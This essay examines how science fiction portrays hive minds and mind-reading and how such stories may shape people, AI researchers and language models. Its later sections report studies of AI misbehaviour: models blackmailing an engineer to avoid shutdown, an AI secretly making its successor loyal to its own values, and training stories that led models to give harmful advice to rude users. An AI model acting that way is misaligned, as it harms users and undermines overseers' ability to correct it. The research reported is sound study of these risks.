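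Some invented numbers show how this can give two peaceful civilisations reason to attack each other. Suppose that a first strike always succeeds and does the attacker 1 unit of harm, while being struck does 100. Each side is then better off striking first if the chance that the other will strike is more than 1 per cent. A is peaceful but only 98 per cent sure that B is too, so A has a reason to attack. B is also peaceful but can guess that A has such doubts, so B has a reason to attack as well. Better intentions would not help unless the other side could see them.

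This result depends heavily on the numbers. If the attacker lost 50 units by striking, or if the victim could hit back, a 2 per cent doubt would no longer justify a strike. Changkun likewise argues in *Dark Forest Theory* that the novel's two principles are not enough to produce a dark forest, and adds further conditions before modelling it as a game in which the players have incomplete information. Luo Ji's conclusion therefore applies to one kind of universe, where weapons are decisive and take few resources to use, and nobody can verify anything.

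Two Trisolarans standing face to face can each see what the other intends, and each can see that the other sees it, so no chain of suspicion forms between them. If both are peaceful, neither has anything to fear. Trisolarans still go to war because sometimes the other side really is hostile.

The chain of suspicion can form even between crews of the same species who can talk by radio. Late in *The Dark Forest*, five human warships escape into deep space after the Trisolarans destroy the rest of Earth's fleet. Their commanders realise that a ship would be more likely to survive if it took the others' supplies, and each knows that the rest have realised it too. Zhang Beihai, who commands *Natural Selection*, is seconds from attacking when another ship fires on his. Talking could not have saved them, because a commander who planned to attack would have sent the same reassurances as one who did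 not. Even reading each other's minds might not have helped, since each commander would have seen that the others were considering an attack.

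## How writers put such minds on the page

A novel can tell readers what a starship commander is thinking while the commanders around him have to guess. Novelists do this routinely, but it depends on having one mind to follow at a time. Prose presents one thing after another, and a camera films from one place at a time. That makes it hard to portray a collective mind, which may have thousands of viewpoints at once, or a single viewpoint spread over thousands of places. Writers have found several ways around this difficulty, but each can leave readers with a belief about collective minds that nobody has argued for.

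Dorrit Cohn's *Transparent Minds* compares the techniques novelists use to show unspoken thoughts. A narrator can describe a character's state of mind from outside, as in "she was afraid that she was late". The narrator can also use the character's own idiom without quotation marks, as in "Late again, and today of all days", which critics call free indirect style. In Matthews's summary, Cohn thinks third-person narration in this style imitates mind-reading most convincingly. First-person narrators are more restricted because they have to infer everyone's thoughts but their own.

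Matthews's own book moves from stories of first awareness to aliens, hives and posthumans, and compares passages from them with research on the brain. He thinks such fiction can give real insight into consciousness, including kinds that do not exist yet. But readers can't check Vinge's account of being a pack against their own experience, as they can Virginia Woolf's account of remembering. Matthews discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that humans probably can't describe even a bat's experience, and replies that imagination can at least bring us a step closer. The novelists he quotes find this hard. Adrian Tchaikovsky, who has written from the viewpoint of spiders and octopuses, feels "almost a gravitational pull" towards making them human.

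Writers are also drawn to individuals. *Flocking Together* (Caracciolo, 2020) points out that people empathise much more easily with one well-defined character than with a group whose members look alike. It borrows a scheme from the narrative theorist Monika Fludernik, in which a group can appear in a story by acting, thinking or narrating. Most screen hives only act. The audience sees the Borg advance but never learns what advancing is like for them, which is a good way to make them frightening. Letting a group think or narrate is harder.

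### A narrator called "we"

The obvious pronoun for a collective is "we". Natalya Bekhta's book *We-Narratives* (2020), reviewed by Lambert (2022) in *The Stories of Somebodies*, studies narration in this pronoun. Usually "we" means "I and some other people", and one person is speaking. Bekhta focuses on the rarer stories in which the speaker can't be reduced to one person. Susan Lanser had earlier distinguished one narrator who speaks for a group, members who narrate in turn, and a plural "we" that narrates all at once, and Bekhta keeps only the last of these.

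Her model case is William Faulkner's "A Rose for Emily" (1930), a story outside science fiction in which a small town narrates the life of a reclusive woman. When she dies, the whole town goes to her funeral, the men out of respect and the women mostly to see inside her house. The "we" briefly splits into groups with different motives, then returns to a single voice.

Critics disagree about whether such a town is a mind. Alan Palmer and Brian Richardson describe the shared viewpoint as a collective or social mind. Bekhta replies that a group can share beliefs, values and norms without being a separate conscious entity. She seems right about Faulkner's town, where gossip explains everything that a shared mind would. A science-fiction author can stipulate that the group is conscious, but both kinds of group use "we", so readers can't tell from the pronoun alone whether the speaker is a shared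 mind or a group of separate ones.

In Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (2015), a starship's artificial intelligence narrates much of the book. An engineer, Devi, has spent decades trying to make the ship capable of decisions. After an infection ends the attempt to settle a new world, the human crew's dispute over what to do next turns violent. Matthews quotes the ship's account of its response: "Ship decided to intervene. We intervened." The ship refers to itself by name in the first sentence, as a single third party, and speaks as many programs in the second. Readers don't learn from these sentences how the programs reached agreement or whether any objected. The ship later reasons that an entity finds out what it has decided by acting, which suits a narrator that reports its decisions and leaves out the deliberation.

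Other writers use wording that shows the mind is made of parts. A parasite in Tchaikovsky's *Children of Ruin* (2019) calls itself "These-of-We", apparently meaning part of a larger we, and its first sentences break off after a word or two. In Justina Robson's story "Dreadnought" (2005), a living soldier commands a networked army of dead ones, and the narration reads "He/we are uncertain." The slash leaves it unclear whether the commander is still separate from the army.

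Human "we" narrators have become more common, and Maxey (2015) finds that American writers have turned to them particularly since the attacks of September 2001. Nonhuman ones remain rare. O'Key (2020), in *Animal Collectives*, knows of no long work of fiction narrated by an animal collective. He attributes this to the novel form, which developed around the inner life of the private individual. Short stories allow more experiment. Karen Joy Fowler's "Us" (2013) is narrated by laboratory rats, who complain as "we" that breeders have tried to remove the noise of individual personality from them. O'Key observes that this complaint undermines the story's own collective voice.

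Robinson and Fowler needed a way for a group to address the reader directly, and "we" allows this. But a collective that speaks with one voice seems to have one goal, because a sentence like "we want to leave" expresses only one wish. Faulkner avoided this problem, and so does *Mass Effect*, in which Legion says "we" even when its programs disagree. Showing disagreement within a "we" takes extra sentences, though, and writers usually leave them out of action scenes.

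### "I" in several places at once

Ann Leckie had the basic plot of *Ancillary Justice* well before she dared to write it. She told Orbit Books that if she depicted everything a ship and its many bodies perceive at once, the reader would lose the main thread. In Lightspeed's interview *Ann Leckie*, she says that a writers' workshop in 2005 gave her the confidence to start anyway. Her first attempt was "horrendous". She considered various complicated methods before choosing the simplest one, which was to make clear, each time the narration moved to another body, where that body was and what was happening there. In Barnes & Noble's *Sci-Fi Author Ann Leckie on How to Write the Sequel*, she adds that she kept close track of what her narrator should and shouldn't know.

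The second chapter of Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) shows the method. "I was a troop carrier orbiting the planet Shis'urna," the narrator explains, and describes the chill of the vacuum outside its hull. A few paragraphs later it adds that "I was also on detached duty in the city of Ors". No human narrator could use "also" like that, but Leckie doesn't emphasize the word. Then, after a description of the city's canals and their smell, the narrator says "I couldn't see Ors from orbit." This makes sense only if "I" means the part of the ship in orbit, because the part standing in the streets can see Ors. Leckie uses the same pronoun throughout, and the reader can tell from the place names which body is looking.

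This arrangement also frees Leckie from the usual limit on first-person narrators, because the ship perceives enough to know nearly as much as an all-knowing third-person narrator. She described this to Orbit Books as "a nifty short-circuit".

The word "I" implies a single speaker. Readers accept that a mind in thousands of bodies would feel whole because it talks as though it does. Leckie is less sure. In her essay *Here's how artificial intelligence might really see the world*, she discusses patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. A tester shows a picture of a teacup to the right half only and asks for a related object, and the patient's left hand picks up a teaspoon. If the tester asks why, the left half has to answer because it controls speech, but it has no information about the teacup. It may invent a reason, such as wanting to look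 at the pattern on the handle, and the patient believes it. Leckie wonders how many separate "I"s ordinary people cover up with stories like this. If there are any, fluent use of "I" is weak evidence that a ship or a person has a single mind.

First-person narration also makes a machine seem able to explain itself. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a scientist wants to take apart the brain of the robot Klara to see how it works. Klara narrates the whole novel and frequently explains her reasons. Walton objects in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* that she is opaque only in the way that humans are. Real machine-learning models, by contrast, are often hard to interpret because the patterns they have learned do not translate easily into rules that people can understand.

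### Names that lose a part

Vernor Vinge noticed that most fictional group minds had very large numbers of members, and hardly any had three, four or five. Because his own packs were small, he could build their names from their members' names. The pack Wickwrackrum includes an animal called Rum, who dies early in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In the passage that Matthews quotes, Rum first sighs "and could not see the sky anymore", which is one animal's experience. Then the pack's mind is lost, and "there was suddenly no fourth presence". The experience now belongs to the survivors, who notice the death as a gap in themselves. When they later take in a stray called Scar, the pack becomes Wickwrackscar.

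Vinge changes a pack's name when it loses a member so that readers can tell at a glance who is thinking. The names also make a mind look like the sum of its members, as if a pack without Rum were just the old pack minus a quarter. The plot is subtler, because nobody could have predicted Tyrathect's long struggle with Flenser by adding up her members.

### Many mouths, one sentence

A shared mind is invisible on screen, so film-makers often convey it through sound. The Borg address other ships in layered, almost expressionless voices, and viewers understand within a sentence that no individual is speaking. The unison is there for the audience, since a single mind with many bodies would have no reason to speak through more than one of them.

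Leckie uses imperfect unison to show that people do not share a mind. In the second chapter of *Ancillary Sword*, human soldiers who sometimes pretend to be ancillaries begin their morning prayer "in ragged unison" and need a word or two to get in time with each other.

Leckie's ship, on the other hand, sings in parts, so each of its bodies can do something different while contributing to one performance. Leckie told Lightspeed that when she asked herself what she would do with so many bodies, almost her first thought was that she could sing choral music by herself. Stapledon had used a similar image in *Star Maker*, whose joined travellers each know the "contrapuntal harmony" between themselves and the others.

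When a collective mind speaks in flat unison, it suggests that minds which unite must become alike and stop feeling. That belief probably comes more from how the voices are mixed than from any argument. The ship's singing shows that a writer can imagine a single mind whose parts stay different and still feel.

### A human who explains it

In *The Black Cloud*, human scientists do most of the explaining. They broadcast information about human science and language to the Cloud until it can answer, and they work out among themselves how it might have evolved. Matthews remarks that Hoyle never describes the Cloud's individual parts very clearly. Hoyle hardly needs to, since the scientists are there to discuss them. A human witness knows as little as the reader does, so the author can explain the alien to both in familiar terms. Mike Evans serves the same purpose for the Trisolarans.

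Readers may mistake the witness's interpretation for the alien mind itself. Gwyneth Jones uses this confusion in *White Queen* (1991), where the Aleutians at first appear to read human thoughts, but later it seems they may just be extremely good at picking up unspoken signals. Stanisław Lem goes further in *Solaris* (1961), where human experts study a living ocean for generations and their theories remain badly inadequate. Most witnesses in science fiction guess right, often within a chapter, so readers may come to expect that a competent person could interpret any alien mind after a few conversations.

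A writer can also describe how a group moves, without using an interpreter or giving the group opinions. Caracciolo quotes a passage in which James Joyce's Stephen Dedalus tries to count birds as they dart past, and argues that readers feel such motion faintly in their own bodies. He cites an experiment in which people read sentences that implied movement towards or away from the body, such as "open the drawer". They responded more slowly when they had to move their hand in the opposite direction. This supports the idea that understanding language involves the body, but the experiment used sentences about single, simple actions, and it was Caracciolo who extended the idea to whole flocks.

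### The member cut off

Caracciolo also mentions a researcher who studied orcas at a Canadian zoo and built her account around a calf named Athena, who left her mother's side and swam straight towards two children. In Caracciolo's reading, Athena became an individual by leaving her group. Science-fiction writers have used the same device for decades because it gives them a character whom audiences can like and who knows the collective from inside.

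Some stories use a change of pronoun to show a character becoming a person. In the *Star Trek* episode "I, Borg", the crew of the *Enterprise* rescues an injured young Borg drone designated Third of Five, and the engineer Geordi La Forge names him Hugh. Later, Captain Picard pretends to be a Borg again and orders Hugh to help assimilate the ship. Hugh refuses, saying "I" where he had been saying "we". O'Key describes a similar moment in Yoko Tawada's *Memoirs of a Polar Bear* (2011), whose young hero Knut refers to himself by name until a sun bear laughs at him. His first "I" is a sign that he is growing up.

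Seven of Nine, in *Star Trek: Voyager*, was a small child called Annika Hansen when the Borg took her. In episodes broadcast in 1997, the crew of *Voyager* cuts her off from the Collective, and she demands to go back. Captain Janeway refuses, arguing that the Borg took away Seven's ability to choose, so Seven cannot yet decide for herself. Seven answers that this makes Janeway no different from the Borg. The series mostly vindicates Janeway by letting Seven flourish, although Seven keeps her Borg name.

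Stories in which a Borg drone recovers its name suggest that a true self was always underneath, but they support this idea less than they seem to. A new friend gives Hugh his name, and the episode shows no earlier self for him to recover. Seven was a Borg for much longer than she had been Annika, yet Janeway relies on something like this belief when she overrules the only wishes Seven has. Picard is the clearest case of someone who gets his old self back, but he was already an adult when the Borg took him, and they held him only briefly.

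Leckie rules out a hidden self. Breq, the narrator of *Ancillary Sword*, explains that after the surgery, the person an ancillary used to be "doesn't exist anymore to care that she's died". *The Politics of Justice* (2016) notes that Breq insists she is still *Justice of Toren*. The opening chapter of *Ancillary Justice* therefore treats her separation from the ship as an injury. When she finds one of her former officers unconscious in the snow, she recalls that she would once have known the officer's temperature and hormone levels without thinking. "Now I was blind," she says. No earlier self has resurfaced in her nineteen years of pretending to be human, and in a shop she realises that her face has no expression and puts one on.

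A separated member can also provide the ending because, like the Borg Queen, it gives the heroes a single weak point to attack. This saves running time, but viewers may conclude that every collective can be stopped with a single attack.

The last column of the table is interpretation. It lists beliefs that each device could plausibly encourage, but only audience research could show whether people adopt them.

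| Device | Example | What the story needed | Belief it can suggest (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" as narrator | The ship in *Aurora* | A way for a group to address the reader | A collective has one goal |
| "I" in several places | *Justice of Toren* | One guide to many simultaneous scenes | A mind in many bodies feels whole and can explain itself |
| Composite name | Wickwrackrum | A way to track who is thinking after a loss | A mind is the sum of its members |
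| Flat unison | The Borg | An instant sign that no individual is speaking | Minds that unite become alike and stop feeling |
| Human witness | The scientists in *The Black Cloud* | An explanation in familiar terms | A competent person can interpret any alien mind |
| Member cut off | Hugh and Seven of Nine, with Breq as an exception | A sympathetic character who knows the collective from inside | A true self was always underneath |
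| Single weak point | The Borg Queen | An ending | Every collective can be stopped at one stroke |

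## What readers and AI researchers take from these stories

The Borg's flat unison can mislead people about united minds only if viewers absorb beliefs from what they watch. Discussions of science fiction and AI tend to combine three claims: that people absorb beliefs from fiction, that fiction influences AI researchers, and that stories about collective or transparent minds have shaped what people expect of AI. Experiments support the first claim fairly well. The evidence for the second consists mostly of interviews and citation counts, and there is almost no direct evidence for the third.

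### Learning from made-up events

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003, *Learning Facts From Fiction*) had people read short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them false, and then take a general knowledge test. People who had read a claim in a story were more likely to give it as an answer, whether it was true or false, and reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect. They knew they were using the stories, but they also came to believe that they had known the answers before the experiment, even when the answer was an error that people rarely make without reading the story.

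Knowing the right answer beforehand only partly protects readers from errors in fiction. In an experiment described in *More than true or false*, Fazio and colleagues asked people simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest, and two weeks later had them read stories containing plausible errors about the same facts. Readers often repeated the errors even when they had known the right answer. Marsh and Fazio had found in 2006 that warning readers about errors in advance did not help.

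Attitudes are harder to study because there are no correct answers to score them against. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments on "transportation", their word for absorption in a story. Participants read about a psychiatric patient who kills a small girl in a shopping mall. Those who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. It made little difference whether the story was presented as fact or fiction. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than controlling it, so people who already held these beliefs may have found the story more absorbing.

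Labelling a story as fact or fiction also matters little to how people read it. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) found that the reading behaviour of 1,742 online readers did not differ by whether they were told the story was based on true or fictional events.

These results make it plausible that viewers learn from *Star Trek*, but they concern facts that a character can mention in passing, such as the name of an ocean or a capital, and that readers only have to remember. A Borg episode can suggest that copies of a mind always agree without any character saying so. Viewers would have to infer this from the plot, then apply it to a kind of machine that the episode is not about.

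### Killer robots and public opinion

Fiction can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, although people commonly suppose that dystopian fiction does.

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction affects public opinion on autonomous weapons. Campaigners against these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting the public's memories of *The Terminator*. In an article for Good Authority, Carpenter and Young describe a survey that asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science fiction they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would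 have science fiction in mind when they gave their opinions. Neither the question order nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and answering the film questions first strengthened their opposition.

Heavy viewers may differ from everyone else because long exposure to films changed their minds, or because people who distrust military technology enjoy films about it going wrong. Reminding people of films they saw years ago is also a weak test of how those films affected them at the time.

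People's beliefs about a chatbot can affect their conversations with it as well as their survey answers. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes MIT Media Lab research in which people who expected a manipulative chatbot set off a hostile exchange that seemed to confirm their belief. This is relevant if fiction supplies such expectations, but the article gives no evidence that it did in that experiment.

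*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of how people use science fiction when they think about AI. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 of the 60 said they liked it. Eight denied that it had influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. One student had never seen *The Terminator* and still felt influenced by it.

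Most of the students did not expect the films to come true. They thought the films exaggerated real problems, and they often placed anything like a robot uprising one or two centuries away. Fiction had a stronger effect on what they could imagine. They described terrible futures easily and in detail, but their descriptions of good futures were usually short and vague, such as robots that do the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap". Their sample is small and unrepresentative, and interviews cannot show what the students would have imagined without the films.

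Some of the titles the students mentioned do contain distributed minds. Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, directs an army of machines, and in the film *I, Robot* (2004) a central computer takes control of thousands of household robots. People could therefore learn from these films to expect that many machines will act as one. However, Vicsek and Pinter asked about good and bad futures, and their article does not report whether the students imagined one machine mind or many.

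### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading for *What AI researchers read*. They found six roles for literature:

- **Research focus.** A researcher working on network technology recalled that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made the team want a cooler interface, though it did not supply the research idea.
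- **Career choice.** Isaac Asimov's robot stories made one interviewee want to work in cognitive robotics.
- **Community.** A major research centre named two common rooms after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a hint that she ought to read them.
- **Communication.** Researchers use *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator* to explain their work, often by saying how it differs.
- **Ethics.** One cited Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* as an aid to ethical self-awareness.
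- **Possible societies.** Interviewees drew on Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy to think about where their research might lead.

This influence is broader than the usual account, in which a novelist invents a gadget and an engineer builds it. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, points out that such cases are rare and often apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed communications satellites in a letter to a magazine, not in a story. His fictional space elevator did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying unsuccessfully to design one.

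Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard describe their work as a pilot study. Twenty people's accounts of their own reading cannot show how common any of these roles is in the field, and people do not always know where their ideas came from.

There is less evidence of science fiction's influence in published research. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Only 83 (1.4 per cent) used the term "science fiction" or a variant of it. In 31 of these, the mention was trivial, as when a study of video games listed the players' favourite genres. Of the other 52, only 21 named a particular work or author.

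That count probably understates the influence. The search would miss a paper that discussed HAL 9000 without using the words "science fiction", and researchers have little reason to cite the novel that made them choose their career. The count also stops in early 2018, and most of the papers are not about AI. Still, the low figure makes it hard to argue that researchers in this field often build openly on science fiction.

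*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), which applies ideas from anthropology to AI, makes the much stronger claim that Silicon Valley's stories about its own origins are "probably most shaped by mid-twentieth-century Anglophone science fiction". The paper presents this as an interpretation and does not trace the influence through interviews or documents. Its examples do not fit the description especially well, since the play *R.U.R.* is Czech and dates from 1920, and *Neuromancer* and the first *Terminator* film both appeared in 1984. The rooms named after Asimov are better evidence for the claim.

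Schmer-Galunder also argues that AI systems treat people as bounded, autonomous individuals, whereas many societies have understood a person as existing through relationships with others. Mid-century science fiction would be an odd source for that assumption, since *More Than Human* and *Childhood's End* both depict merged minds. AI researchers could have learned individualism from the period's fiction only by drawing on its heroes and ignoring its collectives. A simpler explanation is that novelists and engineers both absorbed individualism from the society around them.

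### Vinge's forecast and OpenAI's "alien mind"

Vernor Vinge wrote both fiction and forecasts about minds that merge. In 1992, the year he published *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he sat on a CHI panel about science fiction. In 1993 he presented an essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", at a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. One possible route he described was that a large computer network and its users might "wake up" together as a group mind. He also expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to change size to suit a problem, much as the Tines in his novel can join and leave a pack.

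Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware and on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, rather than on *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The forecast made his fiction harder to write, because he could not write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than himself. He solved the problem in the novel by inventing a galaxy whose physical laws prevent superhuman intelligence near Earth, so the forecast shaped at least this part of the book.

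Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that machine intelligence was starting to exceed human intelligence "in transformative ways". The title of his essay, *An Alien Mind*, sounds like science fiction, but the reasons behind it are technical. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", because developers repeat a simple optimisation step with enormous computing power and get a system whose overall behaviour they cannot fully explain. He argues that because this process is so unlike the one that produced human minds, nobody should assume the result will follow human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would.

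Pachocki names no novel or film, and the only predictions he cites are those of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. His argument would be the same if he had written "unfamiliar" instead of "alien", so the idea seems to have come from the technology, though fiction may have suggested the word. Fiction certainly affects what readers associate with it. His closing phrase, "an alien intellect exceeding our own", may remind them of H. G. Wells's Martians, with their "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic", but the similarity is poor evidence that Pachocki took the phrase from Wells.

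### Stories in the training text

Stories could also influence AI without persuading people, because language models learn from text that includes fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an early language model, one trained on Wikipedia and novels and the other on Wikipedia alone. The passages that best showed what the novels had added were mostly about characters. This raises the question of whether models also learn from fiction how an AI character should behave.

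Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch on different collections of text. They then gave each model thousands of invented situations with two possible actions, one of which was *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what the people responsible for the AI would want. In one, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers based this situation on a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a narrative.

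The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text and covered the situations in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
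| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and their advantage survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model that had seen extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which counts against the view that frightening stories simply produce frightening AIs.

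Science fiction was only part of the text that this experiment added or removed. The added documents also included imitation research papers, news reports and textbook chapters, and the filter removed most other discussion of AI along with mentions of HAL 9000.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tested more directly how stories affect AI behaviour. Some of its earlier models would blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles Claude should follow, then added about 12,000 machine-written stories in which AIs behave well. Few if any of the stories resembled the test, but adding them reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.

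Kutasov and colleagues think the models most likely learned to expect bad behaviour from AIs through science fiction. Their results are consistent with that but do not establish it, because good stories might help no matter what caused the problem. They are also unsure which feature of the stories matters. Many of the stories show an AI with healthy psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and not being too hard on itself, but any AI character that was kind and ethical might have worked as well.

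AI models can also pick up habits from stories about people. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 short stories about people who ask for advice and people who give it. In 100 of the stories, the adviser reacts to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on this collection gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without the 100 stories, the rate with rude users was about 1 per cent. The models also picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because a helpful character is more like the assistant the model normally plays.

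None of these three experiments compared stories about a collective mind with stories about a single one, or varied whether characters could read each other's thoughts. If resemblance matters as much as *Story Imprinting* suggests, the Borg should have a weak influence on AI assistants and a polite, helpful collective like the Others in *Pluribus* should have a stronger one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

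In the closest experiment on collectives, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on plain statements, rather than stories, about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions learned that "I" meant the model's weights, one running instance, a goal, a set of preferences or a whole family of models. The researchers then asked each version whether an identical copy running elsewhere was itself. Versions that identified with their weights answered yes 70 per cent of the time, and versions that identified with one instance never did. Before this training, the models answered yes less than 1 per cent of the time.

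A little text about identity can therefore change whether a model describes its copies as itself. The models' training data probably included a great deal about hive minds, but this had not led them to treat a copy as the same self before the text was added. Later training may have suppressed an earlier effect of that material.

### The missing study

No known study isolates the effect of hive-mind or transparent-mind stories on people or on AI models. Testing the effect on people would not be difficult. Researchers could write a story about a thousand copies of an AI that run a port, and vary only whether the copies share a single will or argue with each other, and whether the human staff can read their thoughts. Every version would need the same ending, because readers might otherwise react to a disaster rather than to the kind of mind.

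Before and after the story, readers would rate how likely one copy of an AI is to report another's mistake, and how likely the reasoning an AI writes out is to contain its real reasons. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses this before-and-after design to study wording, and includes a set of alarming articles to check that a single reading session can change opinions at all. A similar check would make a finding of no effect informative. Repeating the questions some weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

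Questionnaire answers may not predict what people do, so some participants could also manage a simulated team of AI agents and decide how much to spend on independent checks. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) recommend experiments like this, in which people act within controlled simulations of a future technology. They acknowledge that it is hard to know whether behaviour in a simulated future predicts behaviour in a real one.

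Working AI researchers could take part too, but reading one story in a laboratory is very different from reading Asimov throughout childhood. The experiment is easier with AI models, because developers could train identical models, some on stories about collective AIs and others on matched stories about individual AIs, then ask them Hao and Ho's question about the identical copy.

### When the technology changes the story

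Technology also influences how people see fiction. Vicsek and Pinter held half of their interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. Students in the later group relied less on films and more on their own experience with chatbots. Some thought that using AI had shown them how much the films exaggerated, while others found the films more believable because AI was improving so quickly. The two sets of interviews involved different students, so they show a difference between groups, not changes in individuals' views.

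New technology can change what a story seems to be about, as it did for viewers who saw a chatbot in *Pluribus*. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a man in love with an AI called Samantha learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time. In 2013 this was a startling sign of how different she was from him. Popular chatbots now routinely talk to thousands of people at once, but their instances do not share conversations, whereas Samantha is one mind that knows about all of hers. A new viewer might miss this difference and conclude that the film predicted today's systems.

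Chatbots can also repeat science fiction to their users. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long conversations from March 2024 in which Shanahan coaxed Claude 3 Opus into discussing its own nature. Claude produced a story about an AI named Charlie that longs to speak freely while an organisation watches. Shanahan and Singler trace the imagery of the conversations to science fiction, sacred texts, new religious movements and online communities. Someone who found old stories about machine minds more credible after such a conversation might be mistaking a repetition of those stories for independent evidence.

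## Whether many copies of an AI would act as one mind

The models that Hao and Ho tested almost never described an identical copy as themselves until further training taught them to. Some writers on AI nonetheless expect copies to behave like parts of one mind, because a developer can duplicate a model exactly, run as many instances as the hardware allows and update them all together. If these writers are right, a company with a million AI workers in effect has one employee, and it gains little by asking one copy to check another.

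### The case for one mind

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines a company in which AIs as capable as people do every job. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, sees only filtered reports of what happens at Google, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, answer every customer and review every code change. A central "mega-Sundar" would repeatedly send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learned through written summaries, shared internal states or direct edits to the weights.

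Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because copies would send each other internal states instead of words. Every AI could "perfectly mind meld with every other", and outsiders would see something like a unified intelligence. In *Star Trek*, Vulcans use a mind meld to join two minds by touch. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that any of this roughly describes how such firms will work.

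One short story is narrated by a mind of this kind. The narrator consists of a billion subagents, all copied from one base model, though many have since specialised. The subagents report to a central hub, which judges their work and sends back updates. When several subagents solve a problem together, the narrator trains a single one to solve it alone, then copies that one. Like any distributed mind, the narrator is limited by communication delays, so its higher thinking has to stay in one data centre.

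The story describes what can go wrong more openly than the essay does. The merging process once gave too much weight to subagents with eventful lives, so the whole mind gradually took more risks, although no subagent wanted that. Sometimes a subagent goes rogue and gains influence until the others catch it.

The essay and the story rely on much the same argument:

1. Copies have the same weights, so they have the same goals.
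2. Copies can pass on what they learn without loss.
3. This sharing keeps them alike even as their contexts diverge.
4. A group with the same goals and the same knowledge acts as one agent.

### A collective that keeps its members apart

Some researchers want AIs to pool their knowledge without becoming one mind. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, propose a network of small devices, such as spacecraft or medical scanners, that keep learning throughout their working lives and teach each other. Each device would need four abilities:

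1. **Integrating knowledge.** It combines what it learns from its own sensors with what other devices send, over its whole lifetime. This is hard because a neural network that learns a new task tends to lose an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.
2. **Reusing knowledge.** It learns a new task faster by building on earlier tasks, including tasks that only another device has done.
3. **Requesting and sending knowledge.** It can ask for a particular skill or supply one. The package might contain data, a description of a task or some of the model's weights.
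4. **Organising without a centre.** The devices arrange their own learning and communication, with no authority in charge.

In computer security, for example, one device could meet a new attack, work out a defence and send it to all the others, which would then be immune.

Soltoggio and colleagues acknowledge that science fiction has used collective beings such as the Borg to express fears about collective AI. As a safeguard, they propose that each agent stay independent and keep its own objectives, which would create a "democracy of AI" instead of a few large central systems. Loughborough University's press release about the paper, *Top computer scientists say the future of artificial intelligence*, mentioned *Star Trek* in its headline.

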